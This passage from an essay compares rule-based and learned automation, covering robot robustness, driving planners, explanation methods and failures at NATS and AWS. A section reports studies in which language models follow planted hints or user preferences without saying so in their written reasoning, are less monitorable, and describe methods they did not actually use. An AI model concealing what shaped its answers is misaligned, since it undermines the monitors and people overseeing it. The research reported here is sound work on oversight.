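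| ΔWAM, in *ΔWAM* | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 |

Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, which is fair for a camera turned by two degrees but less so for one moved to twice its original distance from the table. Even so, a person would have no trouble with the tasks in the altered scenes. The scores of π0 and OpenVLA-OFT are much closer together on the unchanged scenes than they are once the camera moves.

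Several of the models tolerate poor lighting because they use a second camera on the robot's wrist, which captures the object from close up and is less affected by the light in the room. When the team blacked out only the overview camera, three such models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of attempts. When the team blacked out all the cameras, success fell almost to zero.

In further tests, adding unfamiliar objects to the table made little difference to five of the ten models, but moving the target object greatly reduced their success. This suggests that they had memorised where the object normally stands instead of learning the task. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. When the team replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success dropped almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for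 the soup.

A taught robot of the kind that OSHA described would react very differently to the same changes, given how it works. It has no camera, so a new viewpoint or dim lighting does not affect it. A different starting pose matters little if the arm first moves to the beginning of its stored path. But if the part lies five centimetres to the left, the gripper will miss it every time until someone moves the part or teaches the path again. Factories avoid this by clamping parts in a fixed position. A learned policy that has memorised where the soup stands has much the same weakness, and is also sensitive to camera changes.

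Testing one change at a time doesn't show what happens when several occur together. If one change leaves 80 percent of the successes and another leaves 70 percent, the two together should leave 56 percent if they act independently. In series of 2,000 trials with pairs of changes, OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than this calculation predicts. A developer therefore can't rely on testing the camera and the starting pose separately and multiplying the results.

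More varied training helps a great deal when it covers the change the model faces. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent when the robot started in a different pose. The same automatic procedure generated the altered training scenes and the benchmark, so the experiment shows that developers can prepare a model for changes they have thought of, but is weaker evidence that they can prepare it for others.

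Later designs handle a changed starting pose better. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses each movement relative to a local frame that the network derives from what it observes, instead of in fixed world coordinates, and reaches 66.0 percent with a different starting pose and 69.7 percent with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* does far better on the starting pose but reaches only 58.4 percent when the layout of objects changes, and its 60.9 percent with a moved camera is 14.9 points behind the best model in its comparison. Strength against one kind of change doesn't carry over to the others. All of these results come from simulation, and a physical arm adds further differences.

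### A written planner against learned ones

The two approaches have competed directly in self-driving cars. A planner decides where a car should go over the next few seconds, once other software has worked out what is around it. In 2023, researchers entered planners in a competition on nuPlan, which combines a large set of recorded real-world driving with a simulator. In the closed-loop part, the planner's decisions move the simulated car, so an early mistake affects the situations the planner faces later.

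The winner, PDM-Hybrid, was mostly written by hand. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the vehicle in front:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road, a its maximum acceleration, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it should have. s* grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is approaching the vehicle ahead. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car accelerates up to v₀. If the gap shrinks below s*, the bracket becomes negative and the car brakes. The formula gives a sensible command for combinations of speed and gap that nobody has tested, and an engineer can check this with a calculator.

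PDM-Hybrid also has a learned part, but it corrects only the more distant points of the planned path and has limited influence on how the simulated car drives, according to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024). The paper behind the winning entry, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), found that its rule-based planner performed strongly in closed-loop driving, while planners that imitated human drivers did poorly without further work.

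The same paper also describes the rule-based planner's limits. The planner never changes lanes, because attempts often ended in a collision while the car was between two lanes. It needs a detailed map and very precise information about its surroundings, which a real car may not have. Developers had already shown learned planners working on real roads, which the paper calls a significant challenge for rule-based ones. The simulator also has flaws. For example, objects can suddenly appear in front of a car that drives faster than the recorded one did. The contest shows that a short formula could beat the learned planners of 2023 in one simulator, but not how it would do against those of 2026.

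### Inputs that no rule foresaw

The missing lane change is typical of how written rules fail on new inputs. The people who write them leave something out, or write a condition that also fits a case they weren't thinking of. For example, the boiler program's rule about cold radiators wrongly diagnoses a pump fault in a house where someone has closed all the radiator valves. The user can see when no rule matches, because the program stops without a conclusion, but when the wrong rule matches, the program continues as usual.

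Learned systems often handle untested inputs better than rule-based ones. The National Academies say rule-based decision systems adapt poorly to unknown situations, and give the example of robots that feed people who can't feed themselves. Earlier designs could handle one type of food, while newer ones based on machine learning adjust to different foods, and to what the person wants to eat next and how they want it offered. Similarly, a language model will tend to interpret a customer's complaint that a parcel "arrived as a jigsaw puzzle" as a report of damage.

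The robot experiments also support this, despite the failures. ABot-M0 received no training on the altered scenes, yet *RoboSeed* reports that it succeeded in 80.03 percent of the 10,030 variations. A robot that only repeats taught movements could not have succeeded in the variations where the target had moved. It is still hard to judge how well a learned system will handle new conditions from its performance in familiar ones. The racing drone, for example, lost to human champions after a small change to the track.

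### Whether errors fall where a task looks hard

An operator could tolerate a system that fails on some untested inputs if it failed only on difficult ones. A pocket calculator is more predictable than that. It adds 3913 and 92 by the same procedure as any other pair of numbers, so it effectively treats all sums that fit on its display alike.

Early language models were unreliable even on most easy tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks included sums, anagrams and questions about cities. For each type of task, the team measured difficulty in a way that matched human expectations, such as by the number of digits to carry in a sum or letters in an anagram. Errors became more frequent as difficulty rose, but the models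 also failed at very simple items, and no LLaMA model got even 60 percent of the easiest ones right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items. The only exception was easy science questions, on which GPT-4 was almost perfect. One model that could add numbers of 50 digits or more might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

These models and their particular mistakes are long out of date. The study also measured difficulty on a single scale for each type of task, although a question can be hard in several ways at once and a model may handle some of them better than others.

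*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover further things that make a question harder, which are how unusual it is, since a model may have memorised a common one, and how much work it involves. In a sample, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

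The method, called ADeLe, then gives a language model a score on each of the same scales. A score of 4 means the model solves half of the questions that demand level 4. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.5 for quantitative, 4.3 for logical and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, demands levels 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model got 90.5 percent of that set right. On a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, it got 13.3 percent. Both sets supposedly test mathematical reasoning, so a developer who had tested only the first would have greatly overestimated the model's score on the second.

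The team trained a separate program for each of 15 language models to predict whether that model would succeed on individual questions. Each program takes the 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess, and outputs a probability of success. The main measure of accuracy is the AUROC, which is the same as the discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues measured in agents. The second is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates.

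| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks the program had seen | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| From entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program gives the second a higher chance of success in a quarter of cases. A language model trained to predict success directly from the question's text did equally well on familiar tasks, at 0.84, but its score fell further on new tasks, to 0.79, and much further on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore have the advantage on unfamiliar material, where prediction is most needed.

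Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, claims about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the research are AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.870 for these two models, but those apply to tasks the program had seen, and an AUROC is not a share of correct predictions. The claim probably overstates the accuracy for both reasons.

In their preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that prediction on new benchmarks weakened most for reasoning models, where AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models. They attribute this to gaps in the data, since the 63 tasks don't cover all combinations of demands and very few questions were hard enough for the best models to fail. The program that predicts failures is itself a learned system, so it is also subject to distribution shift. The 15 models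 date from early 2025 or before, and the tests covered only text, not robots or agents.

With an average gap of four percentage points, an operator could estimate fairly well how many of a thousand unfamiliar questions a model will get wrong. Identifying which ones is harder, and the prediction can't be used to tell what the wrong answers will be.

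## Explaining a single decision

When the two-threshold thermostat turns the heating on at 19.3 °C, the explanation is that 19.3 is below 19.5. This explanation is complete because the same comparison made the decision. Explaining a decision by a system with hundreds of rules also requires a record of which rules it applied, and the builders of expert systems worked out in the 1970s how to keep one.

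### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. It worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules with conclusions about identity and checked whether their conditions held. Each unknown condition became a new goal, which MYCIN pursued through further rules or by asking the doctor. It stored these goals in a tree, together with the questions and rules it had used for each and whether each rule had succeeded.

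*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation with MYCIN. The program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and displayed Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions were already established: the organism was gram-negative (a standard laboratory stain result), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, the rule gave strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

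Typing WHY again moved one level up the tree. MYCIN needed the category to find the organism's identity, so it showed Rule 003, which connects the two. Typing HOW moved down the tree. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, it cited Rule 027, which had given a weight of 0.8 to "facultative" and 0.2 to "anaerobic". When the doctor asked how it had established the gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

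These explanations took little extra work to produce. The rules consisted of about 60 kinds of building block, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule, including a newly added one. It could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. Under Rule 009, for example, a spherical gram-negative organism is probably *Neisseria*. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out *Neisseria* for a rod-shaped organism, it could cite this rule and the condition that had failed.

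### What the rules left out

Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, reported in a 1983 article that its explanations were of surprisingly little use to medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of that article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason, so MYCIN could only repeat the rule. Only someone who knows the reason can weigh discoloured teeth against a dangerous infection that no other drug will treat.

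Some conditions in MYCIN's rules had no medical purpose. One rule applied only if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author assumed that children aren't alcoholics and added the age condition so that MYCIN could skip the question for them. A trace shows both conditions in the same way, as if both were evidence. MYCIN also tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so if it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the reason might be that somebody had entered the alcoholism rule first.

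Adding the missing reasons was difficult. Doctors often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. Each reason also needs a further reason, and for tetracycline the chain soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey addressed this with a program that related 40 rules about bacterial meningitis to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the explanation was that alcoholics can inhale secretions that carry bacteria from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and that their resistance to infection is lower. People had to supply this knowledge separately because it was not in the rules.

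A trace therefore correctly shows which rule a system used, but not whether the rule is sound. Likewise, the thermostat's label doesn't explain why its maker chose 19.5 °C.

A complete trace is also easy to produce for the fitted thermostat. It consists of 96 multiplications, some additions and the resulting value of p. This trace is as accurate as MYCIN's, but no line in it is a reason a person would recognise. A language model performs billions of such operations for every token. Researchers have therefore looked for more readable explanations in the system's inputs, in the text a language model writes about its own reasoning, and in patterns among its internal numbers.

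### Dividing a decision among its inputs

An attribution method gives each input a share of the credit or blame for a decision. One of the most widely used is based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't include i. The term v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change in that average when input i becomes known as well. The first bracket weights these changes so that every order of revealing the inputs counts equally.

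Suppose a lender uses a learned model that estimates the probability of repayment, and approves loans at 0.7 or above. An applicant with a low income and high debts gets 0.30 and is turned down. The average for all applicants is 0.80. To find the output when only the income is known, the software keeps this applicant's income, fills in the debts of other applicants at random and averages the results, which gives 0.60. With only the debts known, the average is 0.70. With two inputs there are two orders in which to reveal them, and each has a weight of one half:

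income: ½ · (0.60 − 0.80) + ½ · (0.30 − 0.70) = −0.30

debts: ½ · (0.70 − 0.80) + ½ · (0.30 − 0.60) = −0.20

The shares add up to −0.50, the difference between the average applicant and this one. Income appears to be the main reason for the refusal.

But filling in debts at random creates unrealistic applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. The software could instead use only the debts of people with similar incomes, and only the incomes of people with similar debts. If low earners mostly have small debts, the output might then be 0.78 with only the income known and 0.72 with only the debts known. The same formula now gives −0.22 for income and −0.28 for debts, so debts become the main reason, although the model, the applicant and the decision are unchanged. Both calculations are valid, but they treat unknown inputs differently, and the customer is unlikely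 to learn which one the lender used.

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets S, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. For images, many methods instead calculate how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score. They display the result as a saliency map, a copy of the picture in which the most influential areas are brightest.

Early tests of methods for explaining single decisions were discouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers. This destroys whatever the network has learned, so a map of what it relies on should change completely. For some methods the map hardly changed, which means it mostly showed the edges in the picture. Simpler methods based on gradients passed the test. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*,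 Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that popular methods often ranked different inputs as the most important for the same decision, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

Later theory suggests that better software won't remove the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2024) proved that for sufficiently flexible models, Shapley values and some related methods can be no better than random guessing at showing whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. A Shapley value compares the applicant with a whole population, but a flexible model can respond to small changes in that applicant's data quite differently from how it behaves on average.

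Changing an input and running the model again is often more reliable. If the applicant's estimate rises to 0.71 when the debts fall from €14,000 to €9,000, the lender can say that the loan would have been approved with debts of €9,000. This is called a counterfactual explanation. It is true of the model because the lender has tested it, but many other changes may also lead to approval, such as a higher income or a smaller drop in debts combined with a smaller rise in income, and somebody has to choose which to report.

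### The working that a model writes

A language model can explain itself in fluent English, which makes its explanations easy to believe. A reasoning model writes out its working before answering, and researchers call this text its chain of thought. The text is part of the computation, because each new token depends on the tokens before it, whereas a separate method produces a post-hoc explanation after the decision. But the chain of thought may leave out something that affected the answer.

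Researchers use planted hints to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a test Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

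Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters can be downloaded), using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the working openly relied on the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. Young also searched for keywords such as "professor", separately in the working and in the final answer. The table shows half of the models.

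| Model (percent of cases) | Working acknowledges the hint (judge) | Working contains a keyword | Final answer contains a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice as high as in Anthropic's test. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the online version of the model may have changed. The rates therefore can't be treated as fixed properties of the models. They depend just as much on how acknowledgement is defined. A second classifier, which accepted almost any mention of the professor, counted 97.3 percent of the cases with that hint as acknowledged, while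 Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only 53.9 percent. Many models evidently mentioned the professor and then argued for the professor's answer as if they had reached it on their own.

Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 cases from the same experiment by where the keywords appeared. They were in the working but not the answer in 55.4 percent of cases, and in neither in 11.8 percent. The keywords included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can easily occur by chance in long working, so the true difference may be smaller. But chance can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B's final answers contained no keywords across 819 cases.

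Models also give misleading reasoning on standard test questions, without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports this and finds that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model argues for the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers.

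For AI agents, a more realistic test is whether their written reasoning records the influence of something they have read. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 15 open-weight models received information about a user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a profile or some e-mails reveal the user's politics. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and it either stated the preference or implied it. The team counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information.

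When an answer followed the preference, the team checked whether the working recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The drop from user message to tool result ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. But OLMo rarely followed preferences that came from a tool, so it had few opportunities to conceal them. The team therefore also calculated how often a model followed a preference without recording it:

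U = F · (1 − R)

F is the share of cases in which a model's answer follows the preference, and R is the share of those cases in which its working records the decision. U is the share of all cases in which the answer follows the preference but the working does not record the decision, or F × (1 − R). If a model follows the preference in half of the cases and records the decision in 60 percent of those, U is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. U was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages, depending on the model.

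Instructions to be more open had mixed effects. When the team told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer, the gap in U between tool results and user messages narrowed in seven models but widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models concealed more of the preferences in user messages. A language model did the scoring in this study too. A second scoring model gave higher values of R for every model tested but confirmed the main pattern.

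Working can be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it doesn't have to mirror the computation perfectly, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour a monitor is looking for. That seems right for long tasks, where a model may need to write down a plan to carry it out, whereas it can follow a hint without writing anything. Gema and colleagues measured the benefit in their own scenarios by having GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts to detect tailored answers, which it did with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. Access to the working added 0.01 to 0.02 when the information came from the user and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because its chain of thought is less likely to contain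 incriminating information.

### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also examine a model's internal numbers instead of what it writes. A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so its value means little on its own. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues dealt with this by training a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The substitute has 30 million components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

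For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the output. They remove the weak connections and group related features by hand to produce a diagram of the steps between prompt and answer. The diagram describes the substitute model, so they treat it as a hypothesis about the real model and test it by changing the real model's internal values. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

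The same technique can show where a model's explanation of itself is wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the total, while another works out the last digit precisely. A total in the low to middle nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and you carry the 1. Anthropic suggests this is probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts written by people, but had to develop its own method for doing it.

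The school method adds these numbers correctly, so nobody could have found the discrepancy by checking the explanation for mistakes. The model also gave the explanation after its answer. If it had written out the carrying first, the written digits would have become inputs to the final step, and the description might have been much closer to what the model actually did.

In another example, the model was asked to calculate the cosine of a large number. It wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the network. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there. The failure to find a calculation is weaker evidence than the Texas experiment, because the method detects only part of what a model does and could have missed it.

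Limited coverage is the main obstacle to using circuit tracing for everyday decisions. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published cases are selected successes, so the rate for an arbitrary business decision could be lower. Anthropic estimates that tracing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, and an agent's transcript can run to many thousands of words.

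### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that lenders, courts and hospitals should instead use learned models that people can read. Her main argument concerns post-hoc explanations that approximate a complicated model with a simpler one. If the simple model always agreed with the complicated one, it could replace it. If it agrees in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and a person reading an explanation can't tell whether their case is one of them.

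She also disputed the assumption that readable models are less accurate. One of her examples is a list of three conditions that an algorithm found in the data. It predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or have more than three previous offences. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. A defendant can see that the list treats young men differently and object to that. Like MYCIN's rules, it doesn't explain why the conditions should matter.

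Rudin limited her claim about accuracy mainly to data with meaningful columns, such as age, income or number of offences. The usual reply is that photographs and paragraphs have no such columns, and that no readable model performs comparably on images and language.

Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2019) built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of its training pictures. *This Looks Like That* reported accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks on a standard set of bird photographs. A user can see that the network matched one bird's head with another's, but not why the two heads scored as similar, because an ordinary deep network still calculates the similarity. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that compressing the image file, which a person would barely notice, could lead to matches that make no sense to a human viewer.

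For language, the reply still holds. The leading models in 2026 are all large networks that nobody can read in this sense, and circuit tracing would hardly be necessary if a readable alternative performed as well. For tables of data, Rudin's argument is much stronger, and a lender who uses an unreadable model should at least have compared it with a readable one. A lender could also combine the two kinds. A language model might extract an applicant's income and debts from scanned documents, and a short rule could then make the decision. The extraction would remain hard to explain, but the applicant could check both numbers, and the rule would be as easy to understand as the thermostat's.

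### Who is asking

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) argued that a system should tailor its explanations to the needs of different users. An applicant, an engineer and an investigator can all ask why a model refused a loan, and each needs a different answer.

A loan applicant mainly wants to know whether the lender had the right facts, whether there are grounds to object, and what would change the result. A list of the facts used and one or two counterfactuals are often enough, and the lender can produce both without understanding the model's internals. They don't show whether the lender treats a whole group unfairly, because that depends on the pattern across many decisions.

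An engineer wants to find a fault that will cause other wrong decisions too. Even an unreliable explanation can help if it leads to a test. If a saliency map highlights the snow behind a bear, the engineer can test the classifier on pictures of bears on grass. If the classifier still recognises the bears, the engineer has lost only an hour. A map would do more harm if the engineer took it as proof, or skipped the test because the map showed no obvious problem.

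An investigator needs to know what caused one particular decision, perhaps months later while reconstructing an accident. MYCIN's tree recorded this during the consultation. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a complete log of the model version, settings, instructions, tool results and generated text. The chain of thought in that log is evidence, but it may not mention an e-mail that changed the outcome. The investigator can check by removing the e-mail and running the agent again from the same point. Because the agent may vary from run to run, this takes many runs with the e-mail and many without it. The results show how much the e-mail changed the probability of the decision, which is less than a doctor could learn from MYCIN by typing HOW.

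## How rule-based automation fails

After a failure of rule-based automation, investigators can usually trace the cause to a particular piece of code or the requirement behind it. Typically, the developers overlooked a condition or handled it badly, and the program applied its rules exactly as written when that condition arose. The four failures below follow this pattern, three of them investigated by official bodies and one described by the company involved. Finding the cause can take anywhere from under an hour to many months.

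### One flight plan, two identical programs

On 28 August 2023, a single valid flight plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, caused UK air traffic control to lose its automatic processing of flight plans. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by the UK aviation regulator, the CAA, reconstructs what happened.

A flight plan lists waypoints, named positions along the route. The program that failed picks out the part of each route in UK airspace and passes it to the controllers. Before a plan reaches this program, the European coordination body Eurocontrol adds waypoints. The program found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit. It accepted an exit point only if the airline's original plan also contained it, so it rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added.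 The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there that code stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

The flight now appeared to leave the UK long before it arrived. The program treated this as a critical error, disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same, and both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

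Staff then entered plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period. No safety incidents were reported, but the flight restrictions affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share their abbreviation with another, but a duplicate name alone would not have caused this failure. The original plan also had to include one duplicate but omit both the true exit point from UK airspace and the other duplicate, which had to lie near that exit. The program had processed over 15 million plans without encountering this combination.

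Engineers took almost four and a half hours to isolate the plan. A message system kept the plan at the front of a queue until the program confirmed processing it, which the program could not do in maintenance mode. Each time engineers reconnected the program to the message system, the same plan arrived and stopped the program again. The engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. Nobody contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimated that it then took less than 30 minutes to find the solution, which was to move the plan to another queue. Automatic processing resumed just under six hours after the failure.

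NERL, the company that runs the system, had foreseen duplicate waypoints and specified in its design document that the program should handle them, but the manufacturer missed that logic when writing the code. Tests in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 version would have sent the plan to a person, because it had a separate check for nonsensical routes. That check disappeared when the manufacturer rewrote the software in 2021, and NERL had never known it existed. It took ten months to learn why the program had become vulnerable, even though people had written every line of it.

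NERL defended the shutdown on the grounds that the program could not distinguish one faulty plan from many, and that stopping would alert an engineer immediately. The panel thought the program should have set the one plan aside and carried on. The tests support the panel, since the 2018 version would have done so.

The backup failed because it was a copy. Suppose each of two computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day. The chance that both do is

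P(both fail) = P(first fails) · P(second fails | first fails)

If the breakdowns are independent, this is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But if an input stops the first computer, and the second runs the same software on the same input, the last term is 1 and the backup gives no protection. NERL and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware and connection failures. A second program, written separately, would also help with software faults. NERL has such programs for its most safety-critical systems, including radar, but considered the cost a major obstacle for flight plans. It would have been cheaper to withhold any plan that had just stopped the main system from the backup. The manufacturer agreed in hindsight that it should have done this.

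### A race between two updaters

Redundancy can also create a fault. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia became unreachable because the service's entry in the domain name system (DNS) was empty. DNS translates internet names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two automated processes emptied the entry.

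A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that the others can continue if one fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. After applying it, the Enactor deletes plans that are much older.

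On that night, one Enactor correctly found that its plan was newer, but was then delayed for an unusually long time. Meanwhile the Planner produced many more plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest one. As the second Enactor started deleting old plans, the delayed one reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the latest plan with its own, which was now very old. The second Enactor then deleted this old plan while it was in use. This removed all the addresses and left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

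Both rules were sensible. The failure occurred because the result of the check had stopped being true by the time the system acted on it. A standard remedy is to make the check and the change a single step that no other process can interrupt.

Engineers traced the problem to DNS in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours because other systems could not recover on their own. One of them manages the servers that run customers' virtual machines and must renew a lease on each server every few minutes. So many leases had lapsed that attempts to set up new ones timed out before the system could complete them, which added more work to its queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually limited new requests and restarted parts of the system. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out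 of service because network settings had not yet reached newly started machines.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add further protection. Its account of the outage is detailed but not independent, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* criticizes it for not explaining why the recovery took so long.

### Corrupted data on the Airbus A320

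A program can also apply a correct rule to a number that has changed in memory. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to the US accident investigator's account reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds.

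The suspected cause was one of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A charged particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. In an eight-bit number, 00000101 means 5, and flipping the first bit turns it into 133. Designers can guard against this by storing extra bits that reveal a change, comparing several copies of the data, or rejecting a value that changes faster than the real quantity could.

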